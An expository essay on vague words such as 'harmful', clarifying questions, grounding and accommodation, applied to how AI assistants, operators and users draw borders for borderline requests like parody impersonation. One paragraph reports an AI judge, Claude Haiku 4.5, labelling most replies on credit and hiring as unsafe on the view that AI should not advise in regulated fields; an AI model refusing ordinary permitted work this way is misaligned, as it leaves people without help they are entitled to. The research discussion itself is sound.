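# Clarifying questions and the negotiation of vague words between people and AI systems

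## What are a vague word, a borderline case and a clarifying question?

A clarifying question is one that a party to a conversation asks before going on, to find out what the other party means or has left out. Many of these questions concern vague words. Words such as "tall", "soon" and "harmful" clearly apply in some cases and clearly don't in others, but there is no sharp line between the two, so people sometimes need to ask where the other person would draw one. AI assistants, programs that answer requests in ordinary language, work under written instructions that contain many such words. When a request is a borderline case of one of these words, the assistant can refuse, comply or ask a clarifying question.

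Suppose a company puts an assistant on its website and instructs it to refuse harmful requests. The company is the *operator*, the party that deploys an AI system and sets its instructions. A *user*, a person who sends requests to the system, asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media. The operator and user may be the same person, but often they are not, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists them as separate parties for its model to serve. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) use this request in *Useless but Safe?* to introduce a test of AI models. In their version the model refuses, reasonably in their view, because the wording resembles a common pattern of attack. The user then explains that the question is for a course in social media marketing.

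### Vague words and their borders

A *vague word* has no sharp line between the cases it covers and those it does not. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, notes that anyone can check the sentence "Mary has 11 siblings" by counting, but a person may count Mary's siblings correctly and still not know whether she has "many". A *borderline case* is one where a competent speaker may apply the word or withhold it. The speaker can know all the relevant facts and still be unsure. In an example from Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, someone knows Gloria's precise height but is unsure whether she counts as tall. A speaker who has to choose may call her "tall" on one occasion and "not tall" on another.

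The *cut-off* is the point on a scale from which a given party applies the word on a given occasion. Égré reads "tall" as "of a height above t", where t is left open, and illustrates this with a threshold that follows a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. On those figures, a man of 180 cm counts as tall half of the time, a man of 185 cm about 84% of the time and a man of 175 cm about 16%. The use of a word varies both between people and within one person. Égré recounts that when psychologists asked in the 1970s whether an elevator is a vehicle, people disagreed with one another and were inconsistent in their own answers.

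There is no standard measure of harm, but a rough one for impersonation is the share of viewers who would mistake the account for the real one. Suppose the operator would call an account harmful once it fools 5 viewers in 100, and the user only once it fools 30. They would agree that an account that fools 60 is harmful and that one that fools nobody is not. Accounts that fool between 5 and 30 are *disputed cases*, meaning cases that the two parties would classify differently, whether or not they know it. If there are few such accounts, the operator and user have what can be called correlated usage, which means they apply the word alike in most cases without having agreed on the rest.

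A single scale is a simplification. Égré points out that some vague words leave open which qualities matter and how much each should weigh, as well as where the threshold lies. "Harmful" is one of them. Applying it can require comparing a fake account that fools six people and empties their savings with one that fools thousands for an afternoon as a joke.

Vague words also give rise to the ancient sorites paradox. Ten thousand grains make a heap, and removing one grain never seems to matter, yet a single grain is not a heap. Some philosophers conclude that "heap" has a sharp border that nobody can find, and others that it has no sharp border. An assistant answering a request doesn't need to settle this, because it can't use a border that nobody can find.

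### Ambiguity and missing detail

A word can be unclear without being vague. An *ambiguous* word has several meanings, as "bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. A statement can also be unclear because it leaves out a detail, even if every word in it is clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of someone with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto who says they will visit "one of my sisters". The phrase has one meaning, but the listener does not know which city the speaker will visit.

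The instruction to refuse harmful requests has all three problems. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) observe in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that "harmful" can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm, which makes it ambiguous. The word is also vague, because even within one of these meanings, such as emotional harm, it is often indeterminate whether a particular case qualifies. Finally, the instruction doesn't specify harm to whom. The operator may have had in mind the public figure, the followers of the fake account, the user, or the company's reputation.

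Some writers don't separate vagueness from ambiguity. Égré counts vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the possible meanings are very close together, such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm". Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss the two together for most of their paper because both carry the risks they are interested in. For anyone deciding what to ask, though, the difference matters because the remedies differ. A speaker can resolve an ambiguity by saying which meaning she had in mind, and she can supply a missing detail. Vagueness is harder to remove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* uses the example of "child". A speaker can say that he meant a young person rather than somebody's offspring, but he cannot make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. Listeners would think he was changing the word's meaning for a special purpose.

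An operator can still settle what "harmful" covers on its own website, because it has a special purpose for the word. It can set a rule that labelled parody does not count as harmful there, much as a railway can set a rule that a child's ticket is for anyone under sixteen. Neither has to claim that it has discovered something about the English language. Somebody has to decide what the word will cover, because the operator cannot look up the answer in the word's meaning.

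### Questions about the case and questions about the word

Suppose a user writes, "How do I impersonate our mayor on Instagram?" The assistant asks what the account is for, and the user says it's a parody of her for a marketing course. The assistant then asks whether followers could mistake it for the mayor's real account. The user doubts it, because the account's name starts with the word "parody". The assistant now has the relevant facts, but it asks one more question, "Does a labelled parody count as harmful impersonation?" The user replies, "I'd say not."

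The assistant's first questions, about the purpose and the followers, are *questions about the case*, which are requests for facts. Its last is a *question about the word*, because it is about whether a kind of case counts as harmful. The answers to the first questions would have settled the matter if the user had admitted planning to collect donations in the mayor's name, since that is clearly harmful wherever one draws the line. They could also have settled it the other way if the user had wanted only an essay on how impostors work. Here, the relevant facts are known and the request is still a borderline case, so more facts of the same sort will not settle it.

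Philosophers draw a related distinction between ignorance of the facts and vagueness in a concept. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a boy seems borderline obese because people cannot tell by looking at him. His mother can calculate his body mass index, and a value above 30 settles the question by that test. Some doubts would remain after every possible test, and those come from the concept of obesity itself. A question about the case can remove ignorance, but to resolve the remaining doubt, someone has to say how to use the word.

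In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, a paper on software that screens pictures, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had people label the same 62 pairs of images as safe or unsafe under five written policies. They labelled none of the images unsafe under the most permissive policy and 59% unsafe under the strictest. The researchers deliberately made the policies at both extremes odd (the strictest forbids images of a kiss), so the spread exaggerates how far real organisations differ, but it still shows that whether a picture counts as "unsafe" can depend on the policy.

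Real organisations do differ about impersonation. X's *Authenticity* (2025), the platform's rules on fake accounts, permits parody accounts that meet four conditions:

- a parody, commentary or fan label;
- an avatar that is not identical to the real one;
- a word such as "parody" or "fake" at the start of the account name;
- a similar word in the profile description.

Meta's *Authentic Identity Representation*, which covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, prohibits using a person's name or likeness to deceive, and separately prohibits speaking in another person's voice without authorisation. A labelled parody written in the first person as the mayor could meet all of X's conditions and still, on a literal reading, break Meta's rule about voice. YouTube's *Impersonation policy* requires fan channels to declare themselves in the channel name or handle, and says it should be obvious to viewers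 that the channel does not represent the original creator. Each company has in effect answered a question about the word in advance. These answers leave some vagueness, since "obvious" has borderline cases too.

The user can usually answer a question about the case. Only the user knows what the account is for, although a user with bad intentions may lie about it. A question about the word is usually for the operator, who chose "harmful" and is responsible for what the assistant does. A user who answers "I'd say not" is giving their own cut-off, which the operator never agreed to follow. But an operator that runs a school's website may know more about why its users ask than the assistant can learn from a single message. And when the vague word is the user's own, as in a request for a story that is "not too violent", the user is the authority on both the word and the case.

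An assistant can ask the user a question at any time, but the operator wrote the instruction beforehand and is normally absent from the conversation. This favours questions about the case. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, told the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate (OpenAI, 2025). That advice is about what the user wants and doesn't help the assistant work out what an operator meant by a word.

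Users do not keep the two subjects separate. Zheng and colleagues list replies that a user might make after a refusal. In one, which they class as a justification, the user says they are researching influencers for a marketing class. In another, which they class as pushback without new information, the user denies any scam and says that parody and fan accounts are all over Instagram and are not illegal. The remark about parody accounts adds little about this user's plans, but the user is still arguing that such accounts should not count as harmful. An assistant that listens only for facts will miss this argument, while one that treats it as settling the matter lets the user decide a question that belongs to the operator.

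### Common ground, grounding and repair

*Common ground* is what the participants in a conversation take to be shared between them. Kyburg and Morreau (2000), in *Fitting Words*, borrow the notion from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker and picture it as a blackboard that all participants can see. The blackboard contains general knowledge, whatever is obvious from the situation, and whatever the conversation has established so far. The participants need not believe all of it, since people can assume something for the sake of argument. In the example, the marketing course and the parody label go on the blackboard that the user and assistant share. The operator's instruction is not on it if the user cannot see the instruction, and the operator, who is elsewhere, cannot see the blackboard at all.

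*Grounding* is the exchange of evidence that something has been understood well enough for the purpose at hand. The psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, divide it into two phases. One person presents an utterance, and the partner accepts it by giving evidence of having understood, such as a nod, an "uh huh", a fitting reply or continued attention. In one recorded conversation, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "Have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then answers no. On their account, Alan had not managed to ask his question until Barbara had checked it and he had confirmed it. Understanding can never be perfect, so people aim for understanding "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". This standard rises with the stakes. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, gives the example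 of a man who hates being stood up in public and will want strong evidence that his friend has understood the arrangement. The standard also explains why people can leave vague words undiscussed for so long. They don't need to discuss what "harmful" means while the requests are about pancakes or nerve gas, which are clear cases, but they may need to when a request involves a parody account, which is a borderline one.

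*Repair* means detecting and fixing problems in speaking, hearing or understanding during a conversation. Barbara's "have a car?" begins a repair. Speakers prefer to notice and fix their own problems. Clark and Brennan explain that this saves work, because a correction from the partner generally takes extra turns and the original speaker also has to accept it. A user who writes "how do I impersonate, I mean do an impression of, our mayor" has made a repair within one message. If the assistant has to ask "impersonate her how?", the same repair takes two more messages. Sometimes the problem is the word itself, and speakers then discuss what it means or should mean, which linguists call word meaning negotiation. But repair starts only when there is a sign of a problem, and a vague word may not produce one. An operator and a user can both understand "no harmful requests" by the ordinary standard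 and have no reason to ask what it covers until somebody brings up a labelled parody of the mayor.

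## How much coordination does similar usage give without any questions?

When nobody asks what a vague word covers, each party uses it in their own way and relies on the other using it similarly. This often works, because a word can save a lot of effort even if the speaker and the hearer would apply it to somewhat different things. But that saving is an average over many cases, so it can hide frequent disagreement about borderline ones.

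### Ann's blue book

In *Vagueness and utility* (1994), the logician Rohit Parikh argued that people can benefit from a vague word without agreeing on what it covers. His example involves two college teachers, Ann and Bob. Ann phones Bob from work and asks him to bring in her topology book. When he asks what it looks like, she says it is blue and goes to lunch.

The figures come from a later lecture, *The Sorites paradox, Fuzzy Logic, and Wittgenstein's Language Games* (Parikh, 2021). Ann has 1,000 books. She would call 250 of them blue, Bob would call 300 blue, and 225 are in both groups. They therefore disagree, without knowing it, about 100 books: 25 that only Ann would call blue and 75 that only Bob would.

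With no hint, Bob would look at about 500 books on average before finding the right one. With the hint, he starts with the 300 that he calls blue. The chance that the book is among them is 90%, because 225 of Ann's 250 are, and in that case he looks at 150 on average. In the other 10% of cases he goes through all 300 for nothing and then through half of the remaining 700, on average, which makes 650. The overall average is

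0.9 × 150 + 0.1 × 650 = 200 books.

(Parikh rounds. The exact averages are half a book higher.)

If Bob had shared Ann's set of 250 blue books, he would have had to check about half of them, or 125. Parikh doesn't give this figure. Ann's word spared Bob 300 books, which is 80% of the 375 he would have been spared with a shared set. Agreeing on what "blue" covers before he started would therefore have spared him at most another 75. A question about the book itself, such as which shelf it was on, might have reduced the search further.

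By the same reasoning, Ann's hint can help even if her use of "blue" is only loosely correlated with Bob's. If there are N books, Bob calls B of them blue, and the chance that Ann's book is among those is p, then his average search is B/2 + (1 − p)N/2. This is less than N/2, the average without a hint, whenever p is greater than B/N. In the example, p is 0.9 and B/N is 0.3. If Ann's use of "blue" had nothing to do with Bob's, about 30% of her blue books would still fall in his set by chance, and her hint wouldn't shorten his search on average.

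The hint doesn't help every time. If the topology book is one of the 25 that only Ann calls blue, Bob looks at 650 books on average, more than the 500 he would expect with no hint. He can't tell beforehand when this will happen.

If Bob gets through all his blue books without finding the right one, he knows something is wrong and can keep looking. An AI assistant may get no such signal. If it complies with a request that the operator would have called harmful, the conversation ends and the operator may never hear of it. Parikh's example shows that loosely matching usage is valuable in a search that can continue after a mistake, but it is weaker support for relying on such usage in a single decision that nobody checks.

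### Why speakers keep vague words

Since Ann and Bob want the same thing, they could agree on a fixed point where blue begins. In *Why is Language Vague?* (2025, first version 1999), the economist Barton Lipman asks why people don't do this, and says in the abstract that he doesn't know.

In Lipman's model, a speaker sees something, such as a person's height, and chooses a word. A hearer acts on the word, and both receive the same payoff. Lipman treats a word as vague if the speaker sometimes uses it for a given height and sometimes uses another word for the same height. If one of the two words leads to better results at that height, the speaker should always use it, and if both do equally well, she loses nothing by settling on one. Some precise language will therefore always do at least as well as a vague one.

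Lipman gives the example of a hearer who has to pick out a stranger, Mr. X, at an airport and can see only who is taller than whom. If the speaker has just two words for height, the best language uses one for anyone above the median height and the other for anyone below it. The hearer approaches the tallest person on hearing the first word and the shortest on hearing the second. With three people to choose from and evenly spread heights, this succeeds 58% of the time, compared with 33% for a random guess. Lipman still doesn't conclude that people should give up vague words, because he thinks vague language is obviously easier to speak and that the standard models leave out whatever makes it easier.

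The computer scientist Kees van Deemter, in *Vagueness Facilitates Search*, replies that Lipman's proof assumes the hearer knows the speaker's rule. He thinks mismatches are unavoidable for words like "blue" and "tall". People's eyes differ, for example, so one person can tell apart two colours that look the same to another. In one study of weather forecasts, some people took "evening" to begin at dinner time and others at sunset.

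Van Deemter argues that, given such mismatches, a hearer does better to treat a word as a matter of degree. In his example, one of 1,000 eunuchs has stolen a diamond from the Emperor of China, and a dying witness says that the thief is tall. Suppose the Emperor sorts the eunuchs into 500 who are tall and 500 who are not, and his men search the tall group first. On average, they will search 250 eunuchs if the thief is in that group, but 750 if the witness used "tall" more loosely and the thief is in the other group.

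Now suppose the Emperor recognises borderline cases, and counts 100 eunuchs as definitely tall, 400 as doubtful and 500 as definitely not tall. Van Deemter supposes that the thief is equally likely to be in either of the first two groups. If the men begin with the 100, they will search an average of 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (100 + 200) = 175 eunuchs, compared with 250 if they searched the 500 in random order. Searching from the tallest downwards should be faster still.

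Bob can do the same. Parikh remarked that Bob probably has a larger set of "bluish" books to try after the blue ones. Suppose there are 100 of these, including the 25 that only Ann calls blue. The unlucky search then falls from 650 books to 350, which is better than having no hint, and the overall average falls from 200 to 170. Bob gets this benefit without asking Ann anything, as long as he realises that she may call some books blue that he would call only bluish.

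This explains why a hearer should understand words as graded, but it explains less about why a speaker should choose a vague word when a precise one is available. Égré and Spector suggest that the speaker may be unsure of the facts. In their example, she thinks that about 40 people came to an event but can't rule out anything from 10 to 70. "Between 10 and 70" is safe but leaves out her best guess. "Around 40" brings the listener's beliefs closer to hers. On a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, the gap is 0.65 with "around 40" and 0.89 with "between 10 and 70". Lipman replies that she would do at least as well by reporting her probabilities directly, unless that takes too much effort. He accepts that it does in real life, but argues that standard models don't account for this.

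Experiments haven't settled whether people benefit from vague descriptions. In *The Elusive Benefits of Vagueness*, Green and van Deemter tried to separate the effect of borderline cases from the effects of other features that often accompany vague wording. They describe the benefits for hearers and readers as "proving to be elusive". Van Deemter's arithmetic shows that a graded understanding can help someone who searches in the right order, but it doesn't show that people actually gain from vague descriptions.

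### Two cut-offs on one scale

An operator's instruction differs from Ann's hint because the assistant has to sort requests and cannot keep searching until it finds the right one. As a simple model, suppose that requests have harm scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. The operator calls a request harmful if it scores 60 or more, and the assistant does so if it scores 70 or more. They disagree only about requests between 60 and 70, which are 10% of the total.

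Most of the 90% agreement comes from requests that hardly anyone would hesitate over, such as those scoring 5 or 95. The operator and the assistant disagree on half of the requests scoring between 55 and 75, which is no better than if each had tossed a coin. In any range that contains both cut-offs, the share of disputed cases equals the gap between the cut-offs divided by the width of the range. Agreement therefore falls as the range narrows around the cut-offs, and between 60 and 70 the two disagree on every request.

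The average also depends on which requests arrive. Suppose that 90% of them score below 50 and the other 10% are spread evenly from 50 to 100. With the same two cut-offs, the operator and the assistant now disagree on only 2% of requests, but they still disagree on half of those that score between 55 and 75. An operator who tests an assistant on everyday traffic could therefore measure 98% agreement and learn almost nothing about how it treats parody accounts.

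Researchers partly correct for this with statistics such as Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In the evenly spread example, the operator calls 40% of requests harmful and the assistant 30%. Labels assigned at random at those rates would match 54% of the time. The actual labels match 90% of the time, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.54) / 0.46, or 0.78. For the requests between 55 and 75 alone, kappa is only 0.20.

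On a single scale, all the disagreements go the same way. In every disagreement here, the operator says "harmful" and the assistant doesn't. Van Deemter notes that this holds for "tall", where one person's set of tall people always contains the other's. Ann and Bob disagree in both directions because colour varies in more than one way. Harm does too, so changing the cut-off may not be enough to make two parties agree.

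### People overestimate how far others agree

Parikh assumed that Ann and Bob were unaware of their differences. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested whether people are unaware of such differences. They recruited 1,799 people online and asked them questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Half of the participants compared animals and the other half compared American politicians. They asked each question twice, and also asked participants to guess how many people out of 100 would give the same answer.

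Individuals repeated their first answer 88% of the time, but on average two people picked at random were as likely to disagree as to agree. The researchers grouped participants with similar patterns of answers and estimated that even common concepts have at least ten to thirty variants in the population. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered questions such as "Is a finch smart?", gave similar results. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, but people were divided on whether seals are graceful.

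Participants guessed that about two-thirds of others would agree with them, almost regardless of how many did. Even people who gave rare answers tended to believe they were in the majority. Someone who believes most others agree with them has little reason to ask what another person means.

However, the experiments measured what people associate with a word, not where they stop applying it. Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still point to the same birds when asked to find a finch. So the 50% figure doesn't mean that half of all uses of "finch" are misunderstood. An older result that Marti and colleagues mention is more relevant to the borders of words. The linguist William Labov found in 1973 that people disagreed more about unusual cups and bowls than about typical ones, as the cut-off model predicts.

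People also disagree when they apply words as part of their work. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied five years of records from 24 communities on the discussion site Reddit, where volunteers and automated programs approve or remove comments. Of 4.3 million actions, 13.5% belonged to cases in which two moderators made opposite decisions. Nearly half of these actions came from cases involving an automated moderator. When a program acted first in a disputed case, it removed the comment 95% of the time, while a human who acted first approved it 69% of the time.

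Most of these communities discuss politics or other contentious subjects, so the rate may be lower elsewhere. But the count leaves out undiscovered disagreements, because a comment that only one moderator looked at cannot be a disputed case. Not every dispute comes from a difference over a word. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones, and moderators who disagree about trolling may be guessing differently at what the user intended.

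### People and models on "harmful"

AI models don't automatically use vague words the way people do. In *VAQUUM*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025) had 203 people rate how well sentences such as "There are a lot of apples in the image" fit photographs, then compared the ratings with the probabilities five models gave the same sentences. Two models' probabilities correlated moderately with people's ratings (up to 0.54), while two other models hardly distinguished "few" from "many". These were small models from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may do better.

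Several studies measure agreement on "harmful", "unsafe" or a similar word. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and an AI judge (a model that labels other models' output) labelled the same 1,050 exchanges. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared two experts' verdicts with a model's on whether an AI counsellor's replies were harmful. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and an AI judge decided whether replies broke a specific written rule. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) compared six AI judges with one another in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. The table gives the results for English text. The chance-corrected statistics differ in detail, but all of them give 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement.

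| Study | Who labelled what | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* | Two people and an AI judge, harmful exchanges | 90% | 0.72 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | People and an AI judge, breaches of a specific rule | 87% | 0.71 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | People and other people, same task | 89% | 0.76 |
| *MHSafeEval* | Experts and a model, harmful counselling | 78–87% | 0.33–0.39 |
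| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Six AI judges, safe replies on violence and similar topics | 92% | 0.60 |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Six AI judges, safe replies on regulated advice and automated decisions | 74% | −0.04 |

Models sometimes agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* the two levels of agreement are nearly equal, and in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* the AI judge agreed with one of the two people more than the two people agreed with each other. The *EUDAIMONIA* result rests on only 90 items. Its task also favoured agreement, because the labellers applied a specific rule to each reply rather than deciding what "harmful" means in general.

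The last row shows how a raw agreement figure can hide one judge's disagreement with the rest. The six judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and the replies dealt with matters such as credit scores and hiring decisions. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, called most of the replies unsafe, on the grounds that an AI system shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields. Six judges form fifteen pairs, so if one judge always disagreed with the other five, and those five always agreed with each other, average agreement would still be 67%. More facts about the replies would not have settled this dispute, because the judges disagreed about whether giving that kind of advice counts as unsafe at all.

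A single judge can vary too. In one example from Vishnubhotla and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled a reply safe in English but unsafe in a Hindi translation. It cited a lack of warnings in the Hindi version, but the English version lacked them too.

It is harder to show that disagreements are concentrated in borderline cases, since few studies record how borderline each case is. *IndicSafe* (2026) comes closest. Eighteen people and the model GPT-4o labelled replies in English and South Asian languages as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal, with an average agreement (kappa) of 0.64. Giving partial credit for near misses, such as "ambiguous" against "unsafe", raised this to 0.67. The researchers infer that many of the differences come from borderline cases, but such a small rise suggests that near misses account for only part of the disagreement.

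Some of the mismatch runs in both directions, as it does with Ann's books. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had people relabel prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset that developers use to train and test safety filters. The new labels matched the originals on 72.5% of prompts, while 15.2% changed from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Moving a single cut-off could remove one of these groups only by making the other larger. Changes from safe to harmful were more common among prompts written to disguise their purpose (18.7%) than among plain ones (7.0%), so some of the mismatch may come from what labellers noticed rather than how they use the word "harmful".

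These differences matter little for some purposes. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) tested models that look up documents before they answer, and used several automated safety judges to label the results. Agreement between pairs of judges ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 (kappa), but their scores showed broadly the same trends when averaged over many replies. A developer comparing two models could probably rely on these averages. But a user with one borderline request gets a single decision, and the averages don't show whether the operator would have made the same one.

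An agreement figure also doesn't explain why people disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes. Labellers may misunderstand the task, for instance by judging the user's request when they should judge the reply. The policy may be unclear, as when it forbids "offensive language" without saying whether a teacher may quote some. Or people may hold different values. Better training can fix a misunderstanding, and better wording can clarify a policy. But the researchers point out that clarifying a policy often means choosing between people's values, so the last two causes are hard to separate.

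## How do speakers settle a vague word between them?

People often settle a vague word without asking about it. One person uses the word in a particular way, the other goes along with it, and both then have a better idea of what it covers. If Ann had pointed at a few of her books and called them blue, for example, Bob could have learned something about what she meant by "blue." When going along doesn't work, or one side doesn't want to, people can discuss the word openly.

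### Going along with a word

Kyburg and Morreau describe a farmer and his neighbour looking at two pigs in a pen. One pig is a runt and the other is quite round but not really fat. The farmer says, "The fat pig won a prize." His neighbour works out that the farmer means the rounder pig, because the sentence makes sense only if exactly one pig is fat, and the rounder pig is the only candidate. He could protest that neither pig is fat, but by not protesting he accepts a looser use of "fat" for the time being.

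A word can also become stricter. Suppose the farmer puts the same pig in a pen with two very fat ones and says, "The pig that is not fat won a prize." The neighbour picks out the right pig again, this time by no longer counting it as fat.

The philosopher David Lewis called this *accommodation* in 1979. He compared a conversation to a game with a scoreboard, which records, among other things, how precise the speakers expect each other to be. Under Lewis's rule, which John MacFarlane quotes in *How to Resist Epistemicism* (2019), a remark that would be acceptable only with a different score normally changes the score to fit. If someone who knows geography says that France is hexagonal, listeners relax their standard of precision and let the remark pass. The rule holds only if "such-and-such further conditions" are met, which Lewis's wording doesn't specify. The example of the farmer's neighbour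 suggests that one condition is that the hearer doesn't object.

Speakers have a lot of freedom in deciding what a vague word covers. In *Vagueness as Indecision*, MacFarlane imagines eleven apples on a table, with diameters from 52 to 92 mm. Someone asked for "the large one" will hand over the biggest apple, and someone asked for "the four large ones" will hand over the biggest four. Neither request misuses "large". A hearer can still resist, for instance by saying that there is more than one large apple.

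Accommodating a vague word commits speakers to a standard for applying it. Kyburg and Morreau contrast the pigs with a usurper whom everyone calls "the king" while knowing that he isn't one. People who do this don't feel bound to call other pretenders "king", but a farmer who has called one pig fat would seem inconsistent if he refused to say the same of an equally round pig.

Kyburg and Morreau also propose a procedure for updating what the two people share. The hearer starts with what the new remark conveys and keeps every precise fact already established, such as which pig is fatter. He then keeps as many of the earlier vague descriptions as he can without contradiction. When the farmer's pig stops counting as fat, only the use of the word "fat" has changed, so the neighbour has no reason to reconsider whether another pig's tail is curly.

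This procedure can fail because no adjustment is available or because there are too many to choose from. If three pigs are all immense and the farmer says "the fat pig is going to the fair", the neighbour should be puzzled, because all three are fat on any reasonable standard, and he may suspect a joke or a mistake. Now suppose the farmer mentions "the fat pig in front of the feeder" when one pig is directly in front but only borderline fat, and another is certainly fat but off to one side. The neighbour could stretch "fat" to cover the first pig or "in front of" to cover the second. Kyburg and Morreau think he will choose the smaller stretch, but that if the two are equal he may make no adjustment or wait for more information.

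Accommodation also depends on the right person being able to object. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant for "a harmless way to impersonate our mayor". If the assistant suggests a labelled parody, it accepts a use of "harmless" that covers labelled parodies. That may suit both of them, but the operator who wrote the instruction about harmful requests isn't in the conversation, so the operator's silence can't count as acceptance.

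### Three remarks about apples

The linguist Chris Barker pointed out in 2002 that a sentence such as "Mary is tall" has two uses. A hearer who knows roughly what counts as tall but has never seen Mary learns about her height. If he can already see Mary and has asked what counts as tall around here, he learns about the standard instead.

Barker's idea leads to a simple model of how people settle a vague word. At any point in a conversation, the admissible cut-offs are those that fit everything the speakers have accepted so far. Each newly accepted remark *sharpens* the word by removing the cut-offs that would make the remark false.

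MacFarlane's apple example illustrates the model, with the numbers simplified to whole millimetres. A supervisor in a sorting plant is training a new worker, and both can see the diameter of each apple. An apple counts as large if its diameter is at least the cut-off. At the start, the worker would accept any cut-off from 53 to 92 mm, which makes 40 possibilities.

The supervisor picks up an 84 mm apple and says, "This is a large one." The worker accepts this, which rules out every cut-off for "large" above 84 mm and leaves 32 possible ones. The supervisor then says that a 75 mm apple isn't large, which rules out every cut-off of 75 mm or below and leaves nine, from 76 to 84 mm. The two remarks narrow the meaning of "large" without teaching the worker anything about the size of an apple.

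Her third remark is about an apple on the far side of the room. It looks about as big as the 84 mm one, but from where they stand it could be 83, 84 or 85 mm. She says, "That one's large, too." Three possible sizes and nine possible cut-offs make 27 combinations, and the remark rules out only one, a size of 83 mm with a cut-off of 84 mm, so every size and every cut-off is still possible. But if somebody later measures the apple at 83 mm, the worker will know that the cut-off is 83 mm or lower.

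Because of the third remark, MacFarlane follows Barker in tracking combinations of facts and cut-offs, rather than a list of facts and a separate scoreboard of standards. If the two were separate, hearers would change the standard only when they couldn't make the remark true by adding a fact. Here they could add one, so they would conclude that the distant apple is at least 84 mm across. MacFarlane thinks this is wrong, because the supervisor wouldn't have to take anything back if the apple turned out to be slightly smaller.

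Suppose an operator tells a new moderator that most of the impersonation requests it receives are harmless. The moderator hasn't seen any of them, so she can't tell whether the requests are mild or the operator's standard for "harmful" is loose. Once she reads a few dozen, she learns something about both. Asking about the cases is different from asking what a word means, but after a remark like the operator's, the hearer can also learn something about the word from an answer about the cases.

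Narrowing the admissible cut-offs also limits how far two people can disagree. After the supervisor's second remark, she and the worker could still disagree only about apples from 76 to 83 mm. How much a remark helps depends on which apple she picks. Calling the 92 mm apple large would not have ruled out any cut-offs, because every cut-off the worker was considering already made it large.

In the earlier example of fake accounts, the operator called an account harmful once it fooled 5 viewers in 100, and the user only once it fooled 30. If they agree that an account that fools 60 is harmful, nothing changes, because both thought so already. If they agree that one that fools 15 is harmful, the user has to lower his cut-off to 15 or less, and the disputed range shrinks from between 5 and 30 to between 5 and 15 at most. The user has then given up his old cut-off, as well as learning how the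 operator uses the word. MacFarlane makes this point about the sorting plant, where agreeing with the supervisor means using "large" as she does, in addition to knowing that she uses it that way.

Harm has more than one dimension, so each example settles fewer cases. Suppose the operator and user agree that a fake account is harmful if it fools 15 viewers in 100 and costs each of them $50. This settles the matter for any account that fools at least as many people and costs each of them at least as much, but not for one that fools 40 in 100 and costs them nothing. With apples, one well-chosen example can remove most of the doubt, while "harmful" may need examples for many combinations of features.

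### Undecided or uninformed?

Barker wrote as if each conversation had a cut-off and the participants only partly knew where it was. MacFarlane accepts Barker's model but rejects this description of it. He thinks the participants usually haven't decided on a cut-off, so there is no cut-off for them to know.

His argument starts from the idea that a speaker who means something intends her hearers to recognise what she means. Suppose she calls George tall for an American man. She may be sure that she would count anyone over 195 cm as tall and nobody under 185 cm, but have no view about a man of 192 cm. Since she has no exact cut-off in mind, she can't intend her hearers to recognise one. A blurred cut-off, with degrees of tallness, doesn't solve the problem, because she and her hearers would then have to agree on the exact shape of the blur, which is harder than agreeing on a single number.

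MacFarlane argues against *epistemicism*, the view that "tall" has a sharp border that nobody can find. An epistemicist can reply that people often understand descriptions of unknown quantities. Someone can understand that the Willis Tower is taller than the Empire State Building without knowing the height of either, so a hearer could understand "George is tall" as saying that George is above the cut-off for tallness, wherever that is. MacFarlane grants that this would work if the cut-off were the same in every conversation. But it varies with the speaker's purposes, as the requests for large apples showed, and the description "the cut-off for this conversation" doesn't help the hearer identify it. He compares this to hearing "that's a nice one" from someone who isn't pointing at anything. The hearer knows that "that" refers to whatever the speaker has in mind, but doesn't know which thing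 she is calling nice.

MacFarlane accepts that a vague remark proposes a definite change, but he denies that it relies on one definite cut-off. When the supervisor calls the 84 mm apple large, both people know exactly which cut-offs she is asking the worker to give up. If they didn't, they would each make a different change and no longer share a standard.

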